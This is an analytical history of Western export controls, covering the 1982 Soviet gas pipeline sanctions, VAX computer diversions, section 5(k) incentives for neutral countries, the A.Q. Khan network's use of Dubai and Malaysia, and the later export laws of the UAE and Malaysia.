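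Weinberger, the defense secretary, thought the ban had worked because the allies would not have negotiated without the pain it caused. Shultz had just worked out an agreement with them on trade with the Soviet bloc, but it was mostly promises to study things. Weinberger wanted to drop the penalties on the six companies but keep the June rules in reserve until the studies led to firm commitments.

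Reagan decided against this and lifted the whole ban on 13 November. In return, the allies agreed not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. They also agreed to strengthen controls on strategic goods, monitor financial dealings with the Soviet Union and try to align their export credit policies. In his *Diary Entry* (1982) for 9 November, Reagan called the agreement more effective than the sanctions. France said it "was not a party to the agreement", according to Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of *New York Times* reports. Reagan disagreed with a reporter who suggested that the Europeans had given up almost nothing.

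The reporter had a point, because the existing contracts went ahead and Shultz himself had told the meeting that improvements to CoCom were already under way. The ban had not helped Poland either, where Weinberger said the situation was getting worse.

*Export Control Policy* (Hirsch, 1987) describes a later agreement that supporters of the ban could point to. In 1983 the members of the International Energy Agency agreed to develop Norwegian gas and limit the Soviet share of Western Europe's gas to 30 per cent. By 1987 the share was about 25 per cent, and American officials estimated that it would otherwise have reached 50 to 60 per cent. The officials had an obvious interest in a high estimate, but the ban may well have made European governments think harder about where their gas came from.

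The ban also did lasting damage to American companies. Caterpillar had a contract to sell the Soviet Union 200 pipelaying machines for about $100 million and could not win the business back after Reagan lifted the ban. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984, and most of what it lost went to Komatsu of Japan. General Electric's Italian and West German licensees started looking for other suppliers or developing their own equipment, which would leave Washington with less control over the parts the next time it wanted to restrict a turbine sale.

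### The sovereignty objection

The allies also thought the ban was illegal. The fullest statement of their case is the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), which their lawyers sent to Washington in August. Under international law, a state can normally make rules for its own territory and for its own nationals abroad. The *Comments* argued that the June rules fitted neither principle. Dresser France was registered and operated in France, so it was French, whoever owned its shares. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice had relied mainly on where a company was registered. Goods and technology have no nationality, so a turbine that John Brown built under licence in Scotland was not American just because its design was.

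Some states also claim power over conduct abroad that threatens their security or has direct and substantial effects at home. The lawyers thought neither claim could help the United States here. Reagan had used the foreign policy part of the Export Administration Act, not the national security part, and they found it hard to see how selling a compressor to Siberia harmed anyone in America. They also pointed out that Congress had passed a law to stop foreign governments from drawing American companies into their boycotts, which was much the same thing Europeans were now objecting to.

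Appleton reports that when Dresser sued to have its penalty suspended, US government lawyers argued that a company's nationality should depend on who really controls it. An executive of the American parent's compressor group had the authority to tell Dresser France which government to obey. The lawyers also argued that a company that licenses its technology still owns it, so American jurisdiction lasts as long as the licence. They said that private contracts could not limit the government's power to regulate, and that American courts had to follow the Act even if it conflicted with international law. When Dresser said that the French government had forced it to ship the compressors, the lawyers replied that Dresser had encouraged the French government to give the order.

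The American court refused to suspend the penalty but did not decide whether the United States had jurisdiction. The case became irrelevant when Reagan lifted the ban. In September 1982 a Dutch court ruled in a case involving another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland. It held that the United States could justify such controls as self-protection only if its security or creditworthiness was at stake.

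The American claim over Dresser France was at least arguable, because the International Court had said in the same Barcelona Traction judgment that no single test of a company's ties to a state was generally accepted. The claim over John Brown was much weaker, since it rested on a commercial licence with an American company. But the Europeans' argument depended partly on Reagan's decision to call the ban a foreign policy measure, so it would be less useful against a control that the United States justified on national security grounds, such as the later foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

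The governments never settled the question. During the November talks, the Europeans proposed a joint study of the legal issues, but the State Department refused to make it part of the agreement. Five years later, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany still rejected American jurisdiction over re-exports, foreign products with American parts or technology, and sales by American-owned subsidiaries. Britain, Canada and France had passed laws to protect their companies from that jurisdiction.

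### The VAX computers

A year after the pipeline dispute, West Germany helped the United States stop a shipment of advanced computers to the Soviet Union. This time, CoCom members had agreed to control the goods. Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts had made the VAX computers and had apparently delivered them to South Africa, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983). They were then moved to Europe.

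Some of the equipment was on the Swedish container ship *Elgaren*, which was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. American officials warned their West German colleagues only the day before. TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant because there was too little evidence, and that three appeal judges overruled him while the ship was in port. Officials detained the equipment on 9 November 1983. In Regan (1983), *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*, the US Treasury secretary thanked the West German finance minister for the detention. He described the shipment as a violation of American law, which a Hamburg judge had no duty to enforce.

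More of the equipment reached neutral Sweden. Police and customs officers watched four crates in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend and held them on Monday 21 November, an hour before they were due to leave for the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) called the contents a complete missile guidance system, though VAX machines were general-purpose computers with many civilian customers. The Swedish government then had to work out whether it could send the equipment back to the United States.

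The Pentagon eventually received the computers seized in West Germany. It traded them to the US Air Force for an old IBM computer, which it used to track export licences. Tech Monitor reports that a sign in the new computer centre dedicated the centre to the KGB, "which funded this project".

Officials had been lucky to stop the shipment, and other buyers were evading the controls. TIME reports that Richard Müller, a West German businessman who had been supplying the Soviet Union for years, went on a government blacklist in 1981. Over the next two years, he still bought two VAX computers from Digital's West German subsidiary through a company he controlled. To stop such sales without relying on last-minute warnings, the United States needed other countries to check buyers and re-exports routinely.

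### What section 5(k) offered

In July 1985, the U.S. Congress amended the Export Administration Act through *Public Law 99-64* (1985) to give neutral governments a reason to adopt restrictions like CoCom's. Section 5(k) already provided for talks with other governments about export restrictions, and the amendment made clear that this included governments outside CoCom. If talks with a country produced restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the commerce secretary had to treat exports to that country like exports to a CoCom member.

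For a Swiss company buying American computers, this could mean much less waiting. The simpler models, which CoCom members could sell to the Soviet bloc after only notifying one another, would need no American licence. For most other models, the Commerce Department would have 15 working days to decide, or 30 if it asked for more time. If it missed the deadline, the licence would take effect automatically.

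The Act also let the president ban imports from foreign companies that broke American national security controls. The Reagan Library's *Highlights of the Export Administration Act, as Amended, 1985* explains that he could do the same to companies that broke another country's CoCom controls, but only after negotiating with the government concerned and giving CoCom's members 60 days' notice, among other conditions. The Toshiba affair led Congress to make such penalties much tougher in 1988. *The Return of Export Controls* points out that harsher penalties for breaking CoCom controls would make allies less willing to agree to new ones.

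CoCom had its own list of what it wanted from outside governments, which the National Academies set out in 1991:

- import certificates and proof of delivery
- controls on re-exports of listed goods from CoCom countries
- controls on listed goods that the country made itself
- help with checks on buyers, before licensing and after shipment
- cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones

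A neutral country could accept controls on re-exports fairly easily, because it was only respecting conditions that the supplier had set. Controlling exports of its own products was much closer to joining a Western embargo. In 1987 Austria controlled re-exports. Austrian companies promised their government that they would follow the supplier's conditions, and they needed a licence to re-export anything they had imported under a certificate. Austria restricted exports of its own products only to prevent shortages or price swings.

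The United States granted the nine benefits gradually, as each country made progress on CoCom's list. By late 1990 no country outside CoCom had received the ninth, which was still being drafted.

| Country | First benefit | Benefits by late 1990 | Most valuable benefits received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 | Bulk licences for more goods; simpler listed goods without a licence; freer re-export to China and CoCom countries |
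| Finland | August 1987 | 8 | The same as Switzerland |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 | Freer re-export to China |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 | None |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 | None |

The number of benefits each country received roughly reflects how much Washington thought it had done. All five were cooperating to some extent, and CoCom members made some use of the import certificates that cooperating countries issued. Switzerland and Finland had gone furthest, and the United States expected to give Austria the same package by the end of 1990. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989.

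The rewards were smaller than the Act suggested. It specifically promised licence-free purchases of the simpler listed goods, but even Switzerland and Finland had to wait until July 1989 for them. Sweden and Singapore received nothing that the National Academies considered especially valuable. One of their benefits, licence-free trade in the least sensitive goods, soon gave them little advantage, because in 1988 Congress extended nearly all of it to non-communist countries generally.

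So Sweden probably had other reasons to cooperate. American rules on foreign products made with US technology mainly affected industrial countries outside CoCom, including Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Singapore. From January 1985 the Pentagon also reviewed some licences for 15 non-communist destinations where it thought diversion was especially likely. The National Academies found no real penalty for refusing to cooperate with CoCom, but a country that relied on American components had good reason to avoid a reputation for letting them be diverted.

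The VAX seizure may have influenced Sweden too. By early 1987 Sweden had some form of export control arrangement with the United States, and it received its first benefits that July. But Finland, Austria and Singapore received theirs within the next five months, and none of them was on the VAX computers' known route. This suggests that the general American campaign mattered more than the seizure.

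The sovereignty objection persisted. Some CoCom members were reluctant to negotiate with outside governments because they disliked the extraterritorial part of what they were supposed to request. Once a country had a working control system, they were also more willing than the United States to rely on it to deal with re-exports, for which the United States often still required its own permission.

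### Whether less technology reached the Soviet bloc

There is little evidence that diversion fell. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an American estimate that Soviet intelligence acquired more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and over 400,000 technical documents in the five years to 1982, mostly through Western Europe and Japan. That estimate covers the period before the agreements, and there is no matching figure for the years after them. Seizure counts would not settle the question either, because they can rise when more goods are smuggled or when customs officers look harder.

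A case from the summer of 1986 shows that the early arrangements had gaps. About $11 million worth of specialized computers and related equipment passed through Austria to East Germany, and American officials thought it had probably gone on to the Soviet Union. They called it one of the biggest unauthorized transfers of its kind, but according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *The Nation* (1986), nobody had broken any law. Austria received its first 5(k) benefits the following year.

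Smugglers were still trying to evade the controls after all five countries had begun to receive benefits. In December 1988, American customs officers arrested a man in Miami who had allegedly tried to send a $1.1 million VAX computer to Bulgaria. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the investigation covered eight foreign countries and named three of them: Libya, Iran and Iraq. Smugglers may have been moving their business to countries that had made no promises to the United States, although one case is not enough to show this.

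## How the A.Q. Khan network used Dubai and Malaysia

A.Q. Khan's nuclear network is a clearer example of smugglers using countries that had made few commitments to control exports. Between 2000 and 2003 it tried to supply Libya with 10,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. European engineers found much of the equipment, a small factory in Malaysia made some of the parts, and traders in Dubai received the goods and sent them on. Each government could see only the part of the business in its own country, which usually looked like ordinary trade.

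### From buying to selling

In 1972 Khan joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment consortium. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he left suddenly for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. He then bought the equipment for an enrichment plant piece by piece from Western companies. In his 2007 testimony to the US Congress, *Nuclear Black Markets*, Albright credits Khan with being the first to see that this was possible.

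In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also moving to a better centrifuge, which left him with older parts to sell. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* describes how the flow through his black-market channels gradually reversed, from imports to exports. Pakistan's export rules of 2000 exempted agencies under the defence ministry, but Khan does not seem to have needed the exemption, because hardly anyone supervised him. An aide to President Pervez Musharraf said he had "a complete blank check". Pakistan's government maintained that he had acted without its knowledge. Laufer is less sure, since military officials from Khan's laboratory travelled with him to North Korea.

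Iran received drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes a later delivery. The release is based largely on interviews with B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became Khan's chief lieutenant. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he sent two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran on an Iranian merchant ship. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and was kept in the apartment Khan used on visits to Dubai. Iraq had turned down an offer from the network in 1990 because it suspected a sting. North Korea is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI.

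Khan first approached Libya in January 1984, but the Libyans thought the technology was beyond them. They agreed to buy some in 1991. The UN embargo of 1992 interrupted the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Iranian scientists saw the stored equipment and received some of it, so the network could sell one customer's undelivered goods to another.

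Libya resumed contact with the network in 1995 and received 20 older centrifuges, with parts for 200 more, in 1997. In September 2000 it received two of a better model and then ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. Each machine has about 100 parts, so the network needed roughly a million parts. Khan had largely supplied Iran and North Korea from Pakistan's cast-offs, but Libya's order was too large for that, so he needed private companies to make new parts.

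### Dividing up the work

The IAEA found that the know-how for the centrifuges came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated the deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. It named 13 countries from which companies or individuals had contributed to the Libyan order. Albright quotes Abdul Minty, a South African diplomat, who estimated that the whole network operated in 30 to 40 countries.

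Tahir gave Malaysian police much of the following account of where the goods and services for Libya came from.

| Place | What the network obtained or arranged there |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from a German company's subsidiary |
| Malaysia | 14 types of machined aluminium part |
| Switzerland | Valves and other components, and machine tools for the Malaysian factory |
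| Turkey | Electrical cabinets, voltage regulators, aluminium castings and dynamos |
| Spain | Equipment for a workshop in Libya, and courses for Libyan technicians |
| Italy | A furnace for the workshop |
| South Africa | Pipes for the workshop, which Libya paid for but never received |
| Dubai | Front companies, storage and onward shipping |

The workshop was supposed to make whatever parts Libya could not get from abroad. Some suppliers knew or guessed what they were working on, especially those who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Others did not realise, because many of the parts resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. An official in Singapore who looked into the aluminium would have found a German subsidiary selling uncontrolled metal to a machine shop in Malaysia, and an official in Malaysia would have found the machine shop selling parts to a trader in Dubai.

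Tahir described the network as loose, with no rigid hierarchy, head or deputy head. He had a reason to play down his own rank, but his description is plausible, because an engineer who arranged valves from Switzerland did not need to know who was supplying voltage regulators from Turkey. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, calls most of the central figures "well-to-do Anglo-Saxons" who exploited gaps in export law out of greed. They were businessmen rather than terrorists, but of the seven European and Turkish middlemen whom Malaysian police named, two were German, two Swiss, two Turkish and only one British.

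### What Dubai offered

Tahir took over his family's trading company, SMB Group, when his father died in 1985. He got to know Khan after winning contracts to sell air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested* reported that by 2004 SMB was in the computer business and President George W. Bush was describing Tahir as Khan's "chief financial officer and money launderer".

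An established trading company was good cover, since traders in Dubai routinely buy goods they have no use for themselves. The city was also a convenient place to meet, and Khan and Tahir held several of their discussions with the Libyans there between 1998 and 2002.

The network could store and repackage goods in Dubai's free zones, which RUSI describes as unregulated. Customs officers there had little reason to ask what a cargo contained or whether its next destination matched the supplier's paperwork.

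The network used several company names. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, sent its four shipments to Aryash Trading Company. A packing list from August 2002, some months before the first shipment, gave the address of Gulf Technical Industries, but the goods went to a third company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. Peter Griffin, a British engineer, set up Gulf Technical Industries in June 2000, and Laufer calls it a front company. Griffin's son Paul, who later ran it, denied that either of them had done anything illegal.

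SCOPE's records covered the goods only as far as Dubai. Police found no document showing that it had exported anything to Libya, and they concluded that only Tahir and his Swiss consultant knew about the onward shipments. Tahir arranged those himself, loading the goods for Libya on ships such as the *BBC China*, from which Italian authorities removed five containers in October 2003. The parts inside were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, so nobody in Dubai had hidden where they came from. Other suppliers were more careful, and in 2002 Libya obtained uranium compounds in containers whose false labels concealed that they held nuclear material.

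### What Malaysia offered

In 2001 Tahir planned to make the centrifuge parts in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, a former Siemens employee, but took the work to Malaysia instead. He had married a Malaysian in 1998 and become a permanent resident. He chose Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which had about 30 permanent staff at a factory in Shah Alam, outside Kuala Lumpur. SCOPE machined parts for cars and other products, and its parent company, Scomi Group, served the petroleum industry, so an order from Dubai for oil and gas components was not surprising.

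SCOPE was also highly respectable. Dawn reported that its owner was Kamaluddin Abdullah, whose father, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, was prime minister when the police investigated.

In April 2002 the factory hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer Tahir had recommended, as a full-time technical consultant. His father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Urs Tinner brought in machine tools from Britain and France, partly through companies owned by his father and his brother Marco. He took back his drawings whenever a component was finished, telling the staff he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

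The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. (Laufer gives $13 million, probably by confusing the two currencies.) SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police listed 25,442 SCOPE-made parts from the *BBC China*, about 2.5 per cent of the million that Libya's order required. SCOPE did not make the centrifuges' rotating parts, and Libya never received them from anyone else.

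VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported in February 2004 that CIA director George Tenet had publicly named SCOPE as part of Khan's network. Abdullah promised an investigation "without fear or favor". The national news agency ran a headline saying that police had called the allegation baseless in an early statement. Opposition politician Lim Kit Siang criticized the statement as very weak and thought it failed to clear Malaysia.

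The full police report of 20 February cleared SCOPE. It said Tahir and Tinner had misled the managers, and that even Malaysia's nuclear licensing experts could not tell from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. It also said no law had been broken. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such parts, and the country had not yet signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access.

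The managers' ignorance is plausible, given how carefully Tinner guarded the drawings, although the police were bound to attract suspicion by clearing a company that belonged to the prime minister's son. Their legal argument was weaker. They said the Non-Proliferation Treaty controls nuclear materials but not equipment such as centrifuge parts. The treaty does cover some equipment, but it binds governments, and Malaysia had no law applying its treaty commitment to companies such as the machine shop in Shah Alam.

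The police had a stronger argument about Europe. Most of the middlemen came from countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had accepted the Additional Protocol. The aluminium came from a German company's subsidiary. The police implied that the order might never have reached Malaysia if those countries' rules had worked, and they urged the IAEA to investigate the Europeans.

### Why smugglers choose one country over another

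Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, loosely classifies how smugglers use third countries. In transshipment, goods change ships or wait in a free zone without entering the country's customs area. In re-export, as Salisbury uses the term, they enter that area and then leave. Front companies and agents in a third country can also hide the real buyer or seller from manufacturers, licensing officials and intelligence agencies. Less commonly, a network makes or assembles the goods there, as Khan's did in Malaysia and, on a smaller scale, in Turkey. The local companies may or may not know what they are helping with.

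Blackford (2005), in a paper for the Institute for Science and International Security, cited Malaysia and South Africa as states that had not adequately implemented nuclear export controls. Salisbury accepts that weak controls help explain why a network chooses a country, but argues that the country's level of development and the smugglers' personal connections are often just as important.

Many countries had weak nuclear export laws in 2001, so the law cannot explain why Tahir chose Malaysia in particular. He needed a factory that could do precision work, and he already had family, residency and business contacts there. In Dubai he had inherited a company, and the port was well connected. Khan relied less on commercial hubs when he could use Pakistan's own resources. According to Tahir, uranium gas and complete centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 and 2002. Salisbury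 cites the political scientist Justin Hastings for the general point that smugglers with this kind of state help need third countries less.

Salisbury also cites a 2015 study by Ian Stewart and Nick Gillard of 122 cases of illicit Iranian procurement. It placed 38 in China, 13 in the United Arab Emirates, six in the United States, five in Austria, four in Spain, three in Malaysia, and two in Malaysia and Singapore together. These counts do not settle whether smugglers choose countries only for their weak controls. The United States and Austria appear more often than Malaysia, which suggests that other factors matter, but strict countries may also be better at detecting cases, and smugglers do not necessarily ship goods through the country where they buy them. According to the white paper *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks*, researchers still lack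 a systematic understanding of how different networks are organized.

Iranian buyers kept using Malaysia after Khan's network collapsed. Leaked American cables from the late 2000s listed ten companies there, but Salisbury found only seven of them in Malaysia's company register. This kind of business needed an address and a bank account more than a factory. Strict export laws, which both Malaysia and the Emirates later adopted, would make either kind of business riskier but would not remove the skilled machinists or the shipping connections.

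### Watching the network or breaking it

Western intelligence agencies watched Khan for a long time. Laufer reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s American officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him, so that they could keep monitoring him. The agencies then apparently failed to notice when he went from buying nuclear technology to selling it.

Information about the network improved in the late 1990s, when the CIA got inside it through what Tenet's memoir calls "a series of daring operations" (quoted on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, 2008). By April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had evidence linking Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By March 2002 it knew that he was running the network through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia.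 In July 2002 it concluded that the network was central to Libya's whole nuclear weapons programme.

The British and Americans still waited because they wanted to find the rest of the network and learn what Khan's other customers had bought. In January 2003 the committee was becoming particularly worried about how far Libya might get with his help, and that year the two governments decided they had to stop him.

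CIA and MI6 officers did not take their information about Tahir and SCOPE to the head of Malaysia's Special Branch until the evening of 10 November 2003. By then the British had known about production in Malaysia for about 20 months. An earlier approach might have stopped the factory before its first shipment to Aryash. But Malaysian police would have had no export law to enforce, and a visit to Shah Alam would have warned Tahir and Tinner that someone was watching.

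Waiting produced much better evidence. In the spring of 2003, the State Department penalized Khan's laboratory over missile deals but said it did not have enough evidence to do the same over nuclear ones. Musharraf had already forced Khan to retire in March 2001, partly because of suspicions about his exports, and the network had carried on without difficulty. The crates from the *BBC China* gave Washington and London evidence they could show other governments without revealing their informants. Malaysia's prime minister was briefed three days after the CIA and MI6 visit and ordered an investigation. In the Toshiba affair, by contrast, Japan had spent most of a year rejecting American intelligence. The seizure also strengthened the American and British position in talks with Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003.

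But Khan's customers kept receiving goods while the agencies watched. From September 2000 Libya received about two tonnes of uranium gas, a precision workshop, documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, and large quantities of centrifuge parts. North Korea probably received its centrifuges around the start of this period. Tahir said he sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and another container of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004.

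In Libya the delay turned out to do little harm. The country had no rotating parts for its new centrifuges, much of the equipment had barely been unpacked, and after December 2003 inspectors could account for what it had bought. But the IAEA found that network members had much of their sensitive information in electronic form, including material on nuclear weapons, and some of it was more recent than a related document found in Iran. Nobody can be sure who has copies. Stopping the network in 2000 might have limited how far the design files spread, although some may already have been in circulation. It would also have meant confronting Pakistan with much weaker evidence.

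### Why so few went to prison

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. Khan's status as a national hero made a serious punishment politically impossible. He remained under house arrest, but Time reports that Pakistan lifted all restrictions on his movements within the country in 2009. Pakistan passed a new export control law in September 2004, with prison terms of up to 14 years, but did not apply it to past offences. It had detained about a dozen of his associates, but it prosecuted nobody and released the last of them in May 2006.

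Malaysia arrested Tahir on 28 May 2004 under its Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. The Act let Malaysia hold him even though it had no export offence to charge him with, but it also meant that no court tested the evidence. Malaysia released him in June 2008. A Malaysian official told reporters that there was "no necessity to hold him", according to the Taipei Times (2008), but did not say whether investigators thought he was innocent. SCOPE's managers faced no charges.

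The European suppliers lived in countries with much stricter laws, but few of them went to prison either. In early 2008, American RadioWorks counted only four people who had been brought to justice, out of dozens of people and businesses suspected in some 30 countries. Three were businessmen in South Africa, and the fourth served four months in the Netherlands. Henk Slebos, one of Khan's main European contacts, had received a reduced sentence there, which Butler, Salama and Spector (2006) criticized as far too light. In Germany, the first trial of Gotthard Lerch, widely considered Khan's chief liaison in Europe, collapsed after the judge accused prosecutors of misconduct.

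Albright blames much of this on prosecutors who rarely worked together across borders. The division of labour that had hidden the network from licensing officials also made it hard to prosecute, because a court in one country might need documents from three others to show that a supplier knew where his goods were going. Export laws also had a serious loophole, because a trading company could buy dual-use goods by giving a false but believable use, and the manufacturer could then truthfully say it had known nothing.

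Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, write that the Tinner family turned against the network in 2003 and worked for the CIA. Urs Tinner was at SCOPE until October of that year, so the CIA may have had an informant in the factory while it was still shipping parts. According to Swissinfo, the Swiss investigation began in 2004, after the IAEA gave Switzerland a list of two companies and 15 people it suspected of nuclear dealings with Iran and Libya. German police arrested Urs that October, and Germany extradited him the following year.

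The German broadcaster DW (2012) reports that the United States lobbied the Swiss not to indict the family and to destroy sensitive evidence. In November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of the files. The following May, President Pascal Couchepin explained publicly that they had contained detailed plans for nuclear weapons, centrifuges and guided missiles to deliver the weapons. That was a good reason not to keep the files in a court archive, but destroying them also suited the CIA.

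Some copies survived, and the prosecution continued. In September 2012 all three Tinners pleaded guilty, and the court reluctantly accepted a plea bargain. It sentenced Urs to 50 months in prison and Marco to 41, and gave their father a two-year suspended sentence. Jordans and Keaten report in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that the brothers had already spent longer than their sentences in custody, and that the court treated the family's work for the CIA as a mitigating circumstance.

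Before the plea bargain, the Institute for Science and International Security's *European Court of Human Rights Rejects Tinners' Appeal* argued that the family's help to the CIA should not put them above Swiss law, because other smugglers might then expect to escape prosecution. The institute wanted Washington to encourage a plea agreement. This was a sensible compromise, because the CIA could hardly have penetrated the network without people like the Tinners, and future informants will want to know how earlier ones were treated.

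## How the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia came to adopt export control laws

When the Khan network collapsed, neither the United Arab Emirates nor Malaysia had an export control law that could have stopped it. The Emirates adopted one in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. By then the UN Security Council had required every state to have such a law, and the United States had spent years pressing both governments to adopt one and helping them draft it. Both governments also wanted other things from Washington, so it is hard to say how much the pressure achieved.

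### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. It requires all states to control items that could help someone make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments have to license exports, and they have to control transit, transshipment and re-export even if their country makes none of these items. They also have to control the financing and transport of such goods, check end users and punish offenders.

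The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member. States normally take on such duties by signing a treaty, and the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, records that some states complained during the negotiations that the Council was making itself a legislature. They also asked why the draft did not mention disarmament and whether it would legitimise the weapons a few states already had. The final text addressed many of these concerns, but some distrust remained.

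The duty is binding, but there is little to enforce it. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" controls, so governments can argue about how long a control list should be or how many inspectors a port needs. The resolution created a committee, initially for two years, to report to the Council on what states had done, but set no penalty for a state that did nothing. States that lacked expertise could ask others for help. Much of this help came from an American programme, Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS). Vann Van Diepen, a senior State Department official, told Congress in July 2010 that EXBS had run 98 training courses on transit and transshipment for 37 countries in the previous two years (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Transshipment and Diversion*, 2010).

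In the 1980s, American diplomats had asked neutral countries to help with a Western embargo. The Security Council resolution gave them a better argument, because they could now ask governments to do what the Council already required. But the Emirates took more than three years to pass a law and Malaysia took six, so the argument was clearly not enough by itself.

### The threat to restrict exports to the Emirates

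The United States made its most direct threat on 26 February 2007. In *Country Group C* (2007), a notice asking for public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was considering a new category of countries called "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The criteria included the volume of goods in transit, inadequate controls on exports and re-exports, a proven inability to stop diversion, and a failure to cooperate with the United States on interdiction. Another criterion was that the government was not directly involved in the diversion, so the category was meant for lax governments.

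Companies in a listed country could expect to need more American licences and to wait longer for them while officials checked the buyers. BIS might also refuse more applications or attach more conditions. This would have been a serious handicap for a port that depends on re-exports.

The notice named no country, but many people assumed that BIS had the Emirates in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (December 2010). The Emirati government seems to have thought so too. On 12 March, the last day for comments, its economy minister, Sheikha Lubna, said the government was approving an export control law it had written with the US Commerce Department. Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007) reports that she was "very confident" the law would keep the Emirates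 out of Group C.

The two governments could hardly have written the law in the two weeks since the notice, so the threat probably did not prompt the drafting. It may well have helped get the law finished, since the minister herself linked the two. President Khalifa issued the law on 31 August as Federal Law 13 of 2007. BIS had still not created Group C when Congress took up the idea in 2010.

*UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007), a summary by the state news agency WAM, shows that the law covered most of what the Khan network had done in Dubai. Traders needed permission to export or re-export strategic goods, and the law applied to transshipment and to brokers who arranged deals between two foreign countries. A catch-all control applied to unlisted goods if the people involved knew of a possible military use. The law did not restrict imports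 of strategic goods, because the government did not want to stop the country from acquiring them legally.

The penalties were light. WAM reports a maximum of a year in prison and a fine of 1 million dirhams, about $270,000. *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, lists at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams, or both. A 2008 amendment may explain the difference.

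### The nuclear agreement

The Emirates soon also wanted nuclear cooperation with the United States. Officials expected the country to need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, compared with 16 at the time, and in April 2008 they published plans for nuclear power stations. American law requires a formal agreement before any significant nuclear cooperation with another country. The two governments signed one in January 2009, reopened it after President Obama took office, and signed a new version on 21 May. It took effect on 17 December.

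The Emirates accepted stricter terms in its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States than any other country had in such an agreement. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. If it broke this promise, the United States could end the cooperation and demand its equipment back. The Emirates also had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any nuclear exports under the agreement, and it did so on 20 December 2010.

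The Congressional Research Service describes no condition in the nuclear agreement about enforcing the export control law. Some members of Congress introduced a bill that would have required the president to certify, before the agreement took effect, that the Emirates had strengthened their export controls and curbed illicit trade with Iran. The agreement took effect without this certification, although the Emirates had not yet issued regulations under the 2007 law. Washington had used its leverage to limit what the Emirates could do with nuclear technology, but had asked for much less control over goods passing through Dubai.

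The negotiations may still have encouraged Emirati officials to show results. In September 2008 the ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote to the US commerce secretary listing six operations against Iran-bound ships since June, some joint and some by the Emirates alone. A national committee to oversee the export control law first met in April 2009, a month before the signing. The minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, said, "We will not compromise on issues of security". In June, however, Otaiba called the law a "work in progress".

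The nuclear plans can explain the law only if officials already had them in mind in 2007, which is possible. The Emirates had other reasons to please Washington. It had begun free trade talks with the United States in 2004, and in 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the Emirates worth more than $19.4 billion, including an advanced missile defence system. The Emirates also had its own reasons to worry about an Iranian bomb, since Iran is just across the Gulf.

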